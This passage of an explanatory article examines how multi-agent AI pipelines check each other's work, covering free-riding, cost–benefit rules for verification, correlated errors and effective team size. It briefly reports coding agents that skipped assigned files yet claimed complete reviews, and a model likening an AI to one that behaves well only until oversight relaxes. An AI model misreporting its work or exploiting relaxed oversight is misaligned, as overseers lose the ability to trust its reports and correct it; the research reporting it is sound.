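| 3 | 68% | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |

A group of five agents runs more checks on average than a group of two, but it is more than five times as likely to run none. As the group grows, the chance that no agent checks approaches 10%.

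Each agent in this game bears the whole loss from a missed check, unlike the members of Holmström's teams. When agents share a reward and each bears only a fraction of the loss, they have even less reason to check. The game also has better equilibria, in which one agent always checks and the rest never do, but the agents need a way to know which agent should check.

Unlike the players in the game, the agents in a pipeline act in turn. If the tester could see that the reviewer hadn't read the code, it would know that the check was left to it. But an approval without comments doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code, so the tester still has to guess.

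Experiments with people support only part of the theory. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann's model predicts. But larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, the opposite of what the model predicts. People don't balance their choices as precisely as the model's players do, and in a large group somebody usually volunteers.

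Adding reviewers can also let more mistakes through, even when all of them check, if each checks less carefully. A single reviewer that catches 80% of mistakes misses 20%. If a second reviewer joins and each then catches only 50%, together they miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, assuming their misses are independent. Two reviewers do better than the original one only if each still catches more than about 55%. With three, the threshold is about 42%, so reviewers have to become much less careful before adding more of them lets more mistakes through.

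In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to whether more guards would make nuclear facilities safer. He calls the loss of individual effort social shirking, and describes two other ways in which backups can backfire. First, an added component can cause a failure that defeats the others, as when a new guard helps thieves from the inside. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of doing so, a facility with ten guards has nearly a 10% chance of employing at least one who does. Second, people may take greater risks because they believe the backup protects them, which Sagan calls overcompensation. A coding agent, or the developer running it, could similarly submit less careful work because a reviewer will read it. Sagan's argument, which rests on theory and on cases from human organisations, shows that redundancy can backfire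 but does not measure how often it does.

There is little direct evidence that AI reviewers reduce their effort in this way. A good test would give one model the same work to review each time, vary only the number of other reviewers it believes are involved, and record how much checking it does. The closest result so far is the drop in GPT-5.4's accuracy when Shehata and Li named a single auditor. However, the drop appeared with only one of three background texts, and the model was solving a problem rather than reviewing someone else's solution.

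Other experiments show that extra agents often catch fewer mistakes than designers hope, but they don't show why. Srinivasan and colleagues found that requiring reviewers to approve the work didn't reliably improve coding teams. Pitre and colleagues found that failures didn't fall significantly when teams grew from three agents to seven. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

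Shared blind spots could produce such disappointing results even if every reviewer worked at full effort. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. No copy of the model can recognise 10 of them, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the other 90. One reviewer then misses 20 flaws. Two reviewers together miss about 11, instead of the 4 they would miss if all their errors were independent, and a third finds only one more.

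## When is it right to accept another agent's output unchecked?

Accepting an output unchecked is right when a check would cost more than it saves. Suppose an output contains a mistake with probability *p*, and using a mistaken output loses *L*. An agent that accepts the output unchecked loses *pL* on average. If a check costs *c* and catches a fraction *d* of mistakes, the average loss from mistakes falls to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The check therefore saves *pdL*, and the agent should run it when

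***pdL* > *c*.**

Take a check that costs 3 and catches 80% of mistakes, each of which would lose 50. Whether to run it depends on how often the other agent is wrong:

| Chance of a mistake | What the check saves | What it costs | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 × 0.80 × 50 = 4 | 3 | Check |
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.80 × 50 = 2 | 3 | Accept |

The two choices are equally good at an error rate of 7.5%.

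Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a rule of the same form for a pipeline where each agent can also make its own mistakes. Catching a mistake in the input doesn't help if the agent then spoils the work itself. If that happens 30% of the time, the saving of 4 falls to 2.8 and the check is no longer worthwhile. Their rule also compares each check with the next cheapest one. At a 10% error rate, a check that catches 95% of mistakes costs 4.5 and saves 4.75, so it would be worth running if it were the only one available. But it saves only 0.75 more than the cheaper check and costs 1.5 more, so the cheaper check is better.

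The simple rule assumes that the check raises no false alarms and that fixing a mistake costs nothing. Suppose instead that the check also flags 20% of sound outputs, and that the agent has to redo every flagged output at a cost of 10 each. Out of 100 outputs, 10 of them mistaken, the check catches 8 mistakes and saves a net 40 on each. It also flags 18 sound outputs and wastes 10 on each. The average saving per output falls from 4 to 1.4, less than half the cost of the check.

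A check is also worthless if no result could change what the agent does, as *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves for a similar choice. In the example with false alarms, 31% of outputs that fail the check are mistaken, as are 2.7% of those that pass. If a mistake loses less than about 32, the agent should use even an output that fails, because redoing it costs more than the expected loss. If a mistake loses more than 370, the agent should redo even an output that passes. Very high stakes can therefore be a reason to skip a weak check and redo the work. Redoing the work becomes more attractive as outputs get cheaper.

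Some checks are very weak. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that models reviewing a finished program barely beat chance at judging it. A review that flags good programs almost as often as bad ones has little value, whatever the stakes.

The agent also has to estimate how likely a mistake is, and agreement among peers can mislead it. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) models nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in a tenth of cases they all rely on the same flawed evidence. If that evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, close votes are the most valuable to check. If it makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, unanimous votes are wrong 24% of the time and should be checked first. In that case, starting with unanimous votes leaves 6.7% of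 decisions wrong, compared with 10% if the same number of checks go to close votes.

### When the checker bears only part of the loss

If the checking agent bears only a share *s* of the loss, it gains by checking only when *spdL* > *c*. At a 10% error rate, the check in the table saves the group 4. An agent that bears half the loss saves itself only 2, which is less than *c* = 3, so it accepts the output even though checking would leave the group better off by 1. Checking is in the agent's interest only if it bears more than three-quarters of the loss.

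The error rate that justifies a check rises from 7.5% for an agent that bears the whole loss to 15% for one that bears half and 30% for one that bears a quarter. Even an agent that bears the whole loss doesn't always check, because in the volunteer's dilemma each agent may leave the check to another.

The opposite problem, too much checking, arises when an agent is held responsible for mistakes but not for the tokens it uses. Such an agent gains from any check that might catch an error, including the one in the table that saves 2 and costs 3.

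### Learning how far to trust a peer

On repeated work, a check also reveals something about the peer. Suppose an agent starts working with a peer that is either careful, with mistakes in 2% of its outputs, or careless, with mistakes in 25%. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the peer is careful. The average error rate is then 6.6%, so the agent should accept a single output unchecked. If it expects 100 outputs from this peer, some early checks are worthwhile:

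| Policy over 100 outputs | Average gain compared with never checking |
| --- | --- |
| Check all 100 | −36 |
| Check the first 10, then continue only if they revealed a mistake | +85 |

Ten checks expose a careless peer 89% of the time, and the agent then benefits from checking the other 90 outputs. A careful peer usually passes all ten, and the agent can then skip further checks. If the agent expected only ten outputs in total, it would lose 3.6 on average by checking them all, because it would have no later work where it could use what it learned.

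Language-model agents often don't gather this information. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* found that agents settle on one peer too early. It also found that agents told to balance testing peers against relying on the best one so far often did worse than agents that picked peers at random.

A good record can also stop predicting later behaviour. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) model a player that checks its partner every round until the partner has cooperated enough, then checks only occasionally unless it catches the partner defecting, when it returns to checking every round. A partner can exploit this by cooperating until it is trusted and then defecting. In a 50-round game where trust begins after three rounds, their formula gives an average of four defections before the partner is caught if the player checks a quarter of the time,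 and about 21 if the player checks 4% of the time.

The trusting strategy did well in their simulated populations even when these exploiters were present. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), which used an earlier version of the model, found that trusting strategies do best when the stakes are intermediate and the interaction is long. Perret and colleagues liken the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well only until its developers relax their oversight. A peer's record can also mislead when the peer isn't exploiting trust, for example if a developer has replaced the peer's underlying model.

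*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models check a teammate less as it proves reliable. Four agents had to assemble a four-part password to escape a room. Each knew one part and could pay a coin to check another. A wrong password killed the agent that submitted it, and if nobody submitted one, a random agent died. Three agents ran the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script.

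When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models checked about 60–85% less than they did with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. When the teammate made a mistake in the first game, Opus averaged 2.1 checks per game. The timing of mistakes mattered as well as their number. After two mistakes in consecutive games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at that teammate, compared with 24% when the mistakes were four games apart.

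Gemini 2.5 Flash barely reduced its checking, from 6.2 checks per game to 5.7. It scored worst in every version of the game, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. The game is designed to penalize delay, so heavy checking would do less harm in work without a deadline.

### Needless tests and skipped ones

The game shows whether models respond to a peer's record, but not whether they check the right amount. To measure that, Chu and Huang stated all the odds and costs in the instructions, so that a program could compute the best choice at every point by working backwards from the last decision. They gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with three decisions.

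In one scenario, an agent has to complete a job in domain X, then one in Y, then another in X. It can delegate each job to a partner or pay for a backup that always succeeds. The partner has a 70% chance of being skilled in each domain, independently of the other. A skilled partner succeeds 90% of the time, and an unskilled one 30%. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's skill in X. The backup costs 3.5, and the agent loses 12 if the final job fails.

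If the partner succeeded at the first job, delegating the last one has an expected loss of 3.18, so the agent should delegate. If the partner failed, the expected loss is 5.88, so the agent should use the backup. The result of the Y job doesn't affect this choice. If the agent had used the backup for the first job, it would have learned nothing about the partner's skill in X.

The table shows how often each model made all three decisions correctly, how often it bought a test when skipping was best, and how often it skipped a test when buying was best.

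| Model | All three decisions correct | Needless tests (out of 32) | Useful tests skipped (out of 42) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Agents evidently check too much as well as too little. Across the seven models, agents bought a test in 48% of the cases where they should have skipped it, and skipped it in only 7% of the cases where they should have tested. Telling these agents to check more would probably have made most of them perform worse.

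The needless test described earlier, which cost 0.30 and saved 0.046, let an archive team try out a source before using it. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. Buying it raised the expected total cost by about 2.5%, from 10.009 to 10.262, but this mistake counts the same in the accuracy score as a much more expensive one.

Some models paid for explicit tests but neglected what they could learn from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed something useful about a partner. For example, an agent could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers at an expected cost of 1.837, or follow one adviser at 1.860. Reserving both would show only whether at least one route worked, while following one would show whether that adviser was right. With good decisions afterwards, the total cost was 8.68 for following one adviser and 9.28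 for reserving both. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the lower immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios. Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart in which the agent could buy similar information as an audit, and Sonnet bought it every time.

In real work, an agent has to estimate how often a peer is wrong, and that takes a lot of evidence. In the example at the start, the agent should accept the output of a peer that is wrong 5% of the time and check the output of one that is wrong 10% of the time. The first peer would produce 30 correct outputs in a row only 21% of the time, and the second would do so 4% of the time. An agent that has seen one mistake in 30 outputs still can't tell with any confidence which kind of peer it has.

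Reports of earlier checks can mislead an agent that is deciding whether to accept another agent's output unchecked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

### Colleagues who answer the wrong question

Before an agent can decide whether a check is worth the effort, it has to notice that something may need checking. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 tasks in which a main agent had to question several teammates, each with private records. The main agent had to decide whether any of three candidates met a list of conditions, then calculate a number for the one who did.

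Each task had a version with reliable colleagues and three in which one colleague's first response was faulty. One task involved appointing a mine director who needed a background clearance from March 2026. The right candidate had passed in March but failed in April. In the "wrong context" version, one colleague reported the April result. In the "incomplete" version, another colleague gave the candidate's experience as 5 to 30 years, when the job required at least 12. In the "no reply" version, a colleague missed the first request. In all three, the agent could get the right information by asking again.

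The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the thirteen models.

| Model | Reliable colleagues | Wrong context | Incomplete | No reply at first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 7.7 | 47.5 | 76.1 |

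Most models coped well when they got no answer, which is easy to notice, but badly when they got a plausible answer to a different question. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar result for faulty tools. Agents reported the problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an error message, but only 59% of the time when it returned an incorrect value that looked believable.

GPT-5.6 Sol made almost perfect decisions in Chu and Huang's scenarios, yet it followed up in only 47% of the wrong-context cases, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 5. Asking another question took only one more round, so it was clearly worthwhile. Sol probably failed to notice the mismatch, rather than misjudged whether another question was worthwhile. When all colleagues were reliable, both models used an average of 2.18 rounds, so Opus didn't succeed simply by questioning everything.

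A general warning hardly helped. Huang et al. told four of the weaker models that some colleagues might be unreliable, and accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points when no more than one colleague was at fault. More specific help worked better in the wrong-context tasks, where four of six open-weight models came close to their normal accuracy when told exactly which correction to request. The other two stayed far below theirs.

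### Right answers from wrong notes

Agents can also miss a mistake because it doesn't affect the question they are answering. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, divided the facts of medical cases and disasters among several agents. They gave one agent misleading evidence and added false facts to the notes that all the agents shared. They scored whether the team answered a question correctly, whether it identified the misleading agent, and how accurate its shared notes were afterwards.

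On average across seven models and three sets of tasks, teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time. Their notes scored 43.1% for keeping true facts and excluding false ones. The agents could have identified the misleading agent much more often, since models given the complete, reliable record did so 61–91% of the time.

Many questions could be answered without the false facts. On the medical tasks, two models' explanations contained false facts 14–19% of the time when the answer was correct and 61–72% of the time when it was wrong. To see how the remaining errors could affect later work, Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases where the team had answered correctly but its notes contained false information, and asked for a broader plan covering diagnosis, treatment and next steps. In 43% of cases, the plan was inconsistent with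 one based on reliable notes. Two plans based on the same notes might sometimes disagree too, so false facts may not account for all of the 43%.

The loss *L* in the rule for checking should therefore include losses from every later use of an output. At a 5% error rate, the check that costs 3 saves only 2 on average if one task uses the output. If a second task also uses it and a mistake would lose another 50 there, the check saves 4 on average and is worth doing. An intermediate result that many agents will reuse can be worth checking even when the answer to the current question isn't.

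Wan and colleagues tested a method that compares the agents' evidence, then checks each shared fact against the sources it judged reliable before any agent uses the notes. With GPT-5 on one set of medical questions, the score for the notes rose from 33% to 79%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 86% to 89%. A developer who measured only the answers would have seen little reason to run the checks.

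## How do copied and cheap outputs change the reliability of the whole system?

In the earlier example, an agent was right to accept an output unchecked if it was wrong only 5% of the time, but the same error rate can be too high for a chain of agents. If each of five stages adds a mistake 5% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, about 23% of results are wrong (1 − 0.95⁵). If a check at each stage catches and fixes 60% of new mistakes, each stage passes on a new mistake only 2% of the time, and about 10% of results are wrong.

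| Stages | Wrong results without checks | Wrong results with checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% |

These figures assume that the stages make mistakes independently. Agents' errors can also be correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than chance would predict. Correlation between the stages of a chain reduces the number of wrong results. If all five stages failed on the same 5% of tasks, only 5% of results would be wrong. But a checker that also failed on those tasks would catch none of the errors.

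By the same arithmetic, one final check that caught 60% of all mistakes would work as well as five checks along the way. Checking at every handoff is worth the extra effort only if mistakes become harder to catch or fix as the work progresses.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, found that errors became harder to catch as they passed through a pipeline of agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes, a writer produced a report, and a reviewer read it without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's output. GPT-4o, which also couldn't see the filings, flagged 72% of them at that point but only 51% in the final report. In one illustration, a false figure for Boeing's costs leads to a false percentage increase, which the writer then attributes to supply-chain problems.

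They also found that 58% of the false numbers survived a single check at the end, compared with 16% when there was a check at every handoff. Timing can't explain all of this difference, because agents could act on corrections from the earlier checks but not from the final one. The checks were also unusually good and easy to run, because a simple program compared the numbers with reference values, which most pipelines don't have.

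Repeating this check added little. The first check caught 75.4% of the false numbers, and all three together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar's formula, which multiplies the three miss rates, predicts that 10.6% would escape all three checks, but 23.1% did, because a program that misses a number once will probably miss it again.

### Do teams multiply errors?

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used the tokens in execution traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The estimates were 17.2 for agents that worked separately and 4.4 for teams with a lead agent. People often cite these figures as the factors by which teams multiply errors, but they can't be ratios of failed tasks. The single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9.

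Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply something slightly lower:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures compared with a single agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 |
| Separate agents | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers in debate | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Lead agent with helpers | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Lead agent, with helpers that also talk to each other | 45.2% | 1.03 |

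On average, teams whose members communicated failed about as often as a single agent. The separate agents did worse, but their system joined their outputs without comparing them, so this isn't evidence against voting. The trace-based measure didn't significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. Teams with a lead agent scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where helpers could research separate parts of a question, but 50% lower on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before.

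### How connections decide which information survives

A pipeline can also lose correct information. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent a unique identifier, such as the name of a data source, and measured how far it travelled through the team. The study used 232 tasks from software and data engineering and four fairly small models.

With GPT-4.1 mini, the identifier travelled 96–100% of the way on average when agents were directly connected, 78% when the connections branched out like a tree, and 50% when several branches merged. Across the four models, the pattern of connections explained between 7% and 40% of the variation. Direct connections did well largely because they involved fewer handoffs.

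An agent that merges several reports tends to drop information that only one of them contains. A handoff in a merging pattern lost the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often as a handoff in a simple chain. In one example, a configuration manager passes on the name of a verified software image and a security auditor names a different one. The deployment engineer then writes a complete, valid configuration that leaves out the verified image, so a validity test would not catch the omission.

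The researchers designed each task for one pattern, so the tasks may explain some of the difference, although the effect remained when they balanced subject and difficulty. They also counted paraphrased identifiers as lost and didn't test whether losing an identifier made the team fail.

The pattern of connections mattered less for false information than for correct information. The spread of a planted false statement differed significantly between patterns for only one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B. A pattern that loses correct information therefore can't be relied on to stop false information. An agent that merges reports might even favour a false statement because several branches repeat it, although they all copied it from one source.

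### Votes that share a source

A majority vote becomes less reliable when agents copy the same source. Suppose nine agents each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least five of them are, which happens 90% of the time. But if five of the nine copy one source that is right 70% of the time, those five always form the majority, so the vote is right only 70% of the time, however the other four vote.

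Even a few copies reduce the benefit of voting:

| Votes that repeat one source | Majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (all nine are independent) | 90% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 or more | 70% |

An information cascade can produce copied outputs even when every agent reasons carefully. Agents with shared blind spots can also make the same mistakes without seeing each other's work.

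Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to show how often two agents are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. These are some examples:

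| Error rate of each agent | Correlation | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 helps less here than reducing each agent's error rate from 20% to 15%. A checker from another developer may therefore be a poor choice if it is less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged whether fixed claims were true. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across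 individual pairs, so it is better to measure a particular pair than to assume that different developers' models fail differently.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, they must share at least one error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so checking for contradictions won't detect the mistake.

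### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select the correct answer. Some of the wrong options may be tempting to anyone who doesn't know the law, so the overlap doesn't necessarily come from shared training.

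Models also make similar mistakes when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites earlier research that puts the typical range for people at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an outcome nobody could have foreseen surprises every forecaster. The comparison with people is loose unless they faced equally unpredictable questions.

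A system that picks one of its models' answers will be wrong at least as often as all the models are wrong at once. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models from 21 providers failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

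Correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and knowing whether one is wrong tells us nothing about any other one. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong 12.5% of the time. But the same facts about each pair are compatible with other patterns:

| Possible outcomes, all equally likely | All three are wrong |
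| --- | --- |
| Only the first, only the second, only the third, or all three are wrong | 25% |
| None is wrong, or any two of the three are wrong | 0% |

In both patterns, each agent is wrong half the time and any two agents are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent.

### Effective team size

If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of independent agents that would carry as much evidence:

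*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

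All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable interpretations that most people didn't choose.

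Effective team size measures how precise an average of the agents' judgments would be, and it can overstate the value of a majority vote. When five of nine agents copy one source and the rest are independent, the effective team size is 2.8. But the majority vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as one agent, while a majority vote of three independent agents would be right 78% of the time.

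The scaling law named after Ringelmann extends Kish's formula to teams of different sizes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, assume that the correlation changes with team size as *cN*^(−*b*). The effective team size as a share of the actual one is then

***R*(*N*) = 1 / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^(−*b*)).**

If *b* = 0, the correlation stays at *c* at any team size, and the effective size can't exceed 1/*c*. If *b* is between 0 and 1, the effective size grows more and more slowly as the team grows. If *b* is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team.

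The values *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.85 describe agents running the small model Qwen2.5-7B as they debated MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Ten of these agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 0.85 × 9) = 1.16 independent ones, and 30 are equivalent to 1.17. Adding more agents cannot raise this figure above 1/0.85, or about 1.2.

The researchers also used GPQA and GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with numerical answers. They repeated the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, and ran smaller tests with other models, including a larger Qwen model and Gemini Flash-Lite. In teams of up to 30, each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. To remove peer influence, they replaced the peers' answers with either the agent's own previous answer or answers to unrelated questions.

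The table shows the effective team sizes that their fitted curves give for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Agents | MMLU-Hard, debate | GSM-Hard, debate | GSM-Hard, own answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.8 |

Removing peer influence raised the ceiling on GSM-Hard but not on the two multiple-choice tests. On the multiple-choice tests, the agents mostly agreed before they saw any peer's answer, so debate can't have caused the low numbers.

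These figures measure how varied the answers are, not how much evidence they provide. Thirty agents that all knew the right answer would have an effective size of 1, while 30 that each gave a different wrong answer would have an effective size of 30. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often agents were right or wrong on the same questions. By that measure, even the GSM-Hard teams without peer influence were equivalent to at most about 1.4 independent agents.

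Peer influence had little effect on accuracy, but it made wrong answers harder to spot. The table compares teams whose agents saw only their own previous answers with teams of 30 agents that debated.

| Test | Team was right: debate | Team was right: own answers only | All agreed on a wrong answer: debate | All agreed on a wrong answer: own answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Hard | 57.9% | 58.7% | 30% | 24% |
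| GSM-Hard | 26.4% | 28.2% | 26% | 3% |
| GPQA | 31.8% | 31.3% | 48% | 35% |

When agents worked alone on GSM-Hard, almost every team that reached a wrong answer had some disagreement among its agents, which could have prompted someone to check. After debate, the teams were wrong about as often but far more likely to be unanimous. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent.

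Teams that mixed three model families gave somewhat more varied answers. With 30 agents, the measured effective size rose from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard and from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard. The fitted curves suggest ceilings of 1.9 and 2.9 for the mixed teams, but the measured sizes are well below the curves' values for 30 agents. The agents in these experiments also had identical roles and no tools, so we can infer little from the law about a team where a coder writes a program and a tester runs it.

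### When copying is cheap but checking isn't

Making an output, copying it and checking it take different amounts of work. An agent can copy another agent's file using almost no tokens, but it has to read the file, and perhaps run it, to check it.

Suppose an agent can make a result for 10 units or copy a colleague's. Either result is wrong 5% of the time, and using a wrong one loses 50, so the expected loss is 2.5. A check that catches 80% of mistakes reduces this loss to 0.5. The total expected costs are:

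| Cost of copying and checking | Make it | Copy it unchecked | Copy and check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying costs 12, checking costs 3 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| Copying costs 1, checking costs 3 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Copying costs 1, checking costs 1 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

When the cost of copying falls from 12 to 1, the agent stops making its own result and copies one without checking it. The cost of copying doesn't affect whether a copy is worth checking, because it is the same whether or not the agent checks. Unchecked reuse grows because agents copy results they would otherwise make themselves. As in Rogers' paradox, copying can be the better choice for each agent while the group produces fewer new results. If the cost of checking also falls to 1, the agent copies the result and checks it.

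Cheaper production can also leave more work unchecked if the capacity for checking stays fixed. Suppose reviewers can check 100 outputs a day, 5% of outputs are wrong and each check catches 80% of mistakes:

| Outputs per day | Unchecked outputs | Wrong outputs that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 46 |

Producing ten times as much lets through 46 times as many mistakes.

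AI output is getting cheaper, and so is checking it when a model does the checking. Falling prices therefore widen the gap between producing output and checking it mainly where a check needs something else, such as a person's time or a laboratory experiment.

Lower production costs can also make more independent work worthwhile. In the example above, suppose the cost of making a result falls from 10 to 0.5, while copying still costs 1 and checking 3. Making one result now has a total expected cost of 3.0, compared with 3.5 for copying one unchecked. The agent could instead make three attempts and use the majority answer. If the attempts fail independently, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time, and the total expected cost falls to 1.9.

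The benefit disappears if the attempts share most of their errors. Suppose that on 4% of tasks every attempt gives the same wrong answer, and the other errors are independent. Each attempt is still wrong 5% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 4% of the time. Three attempts then have a total expected cost of 3.5, compared with 3.0 for one. More attempts by the same model would add to the cost without fixing those tasks, but a different kind of check that caught half of the shared failures would save 1 unit per result.

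## Which designs keep the benefits of sharing without the free-riding?

Agents that read each other's answers can lose the differences that make extra attempts useful. The simplest remedy is to have every agent finish an attempt before it sees another agent's. Unlike the training rewards described earlier, this requires no change to the models.

### Independent attempts before sharing

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) compared ways of organising agents on 11 optimisation tasks, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. Every arrangement had the same budget. A program scored each solution, with 0 matching a trivial solution and 1 matching the best known one. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older models. The table shows how much each kind of team's score changed when its agents communicated instead of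 working separately.

| Arrangement | One model | Mixed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One agent solves, one reviews, one refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Agents exchange critiques, then another merges their solutions | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Agents work separately, then another combines their solutions | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Communication helped teams of identical agents a little, but it lowered the scores of mixed teams unless the agents worked separately first. Ann and colleagues call this loss the interaction tax and argue that agents stay close to the first complete solution they read. The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. The average distance between solutions was 0.315 when agents worked separately and 0.229 when an agent combined the solutions at the end, but it was 0.312 in debates.

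The combining step added little. On five of seven tasks, the combining agent copied the best solution at least 80% of the time, and picking the highest-scoring solution worked about as well.

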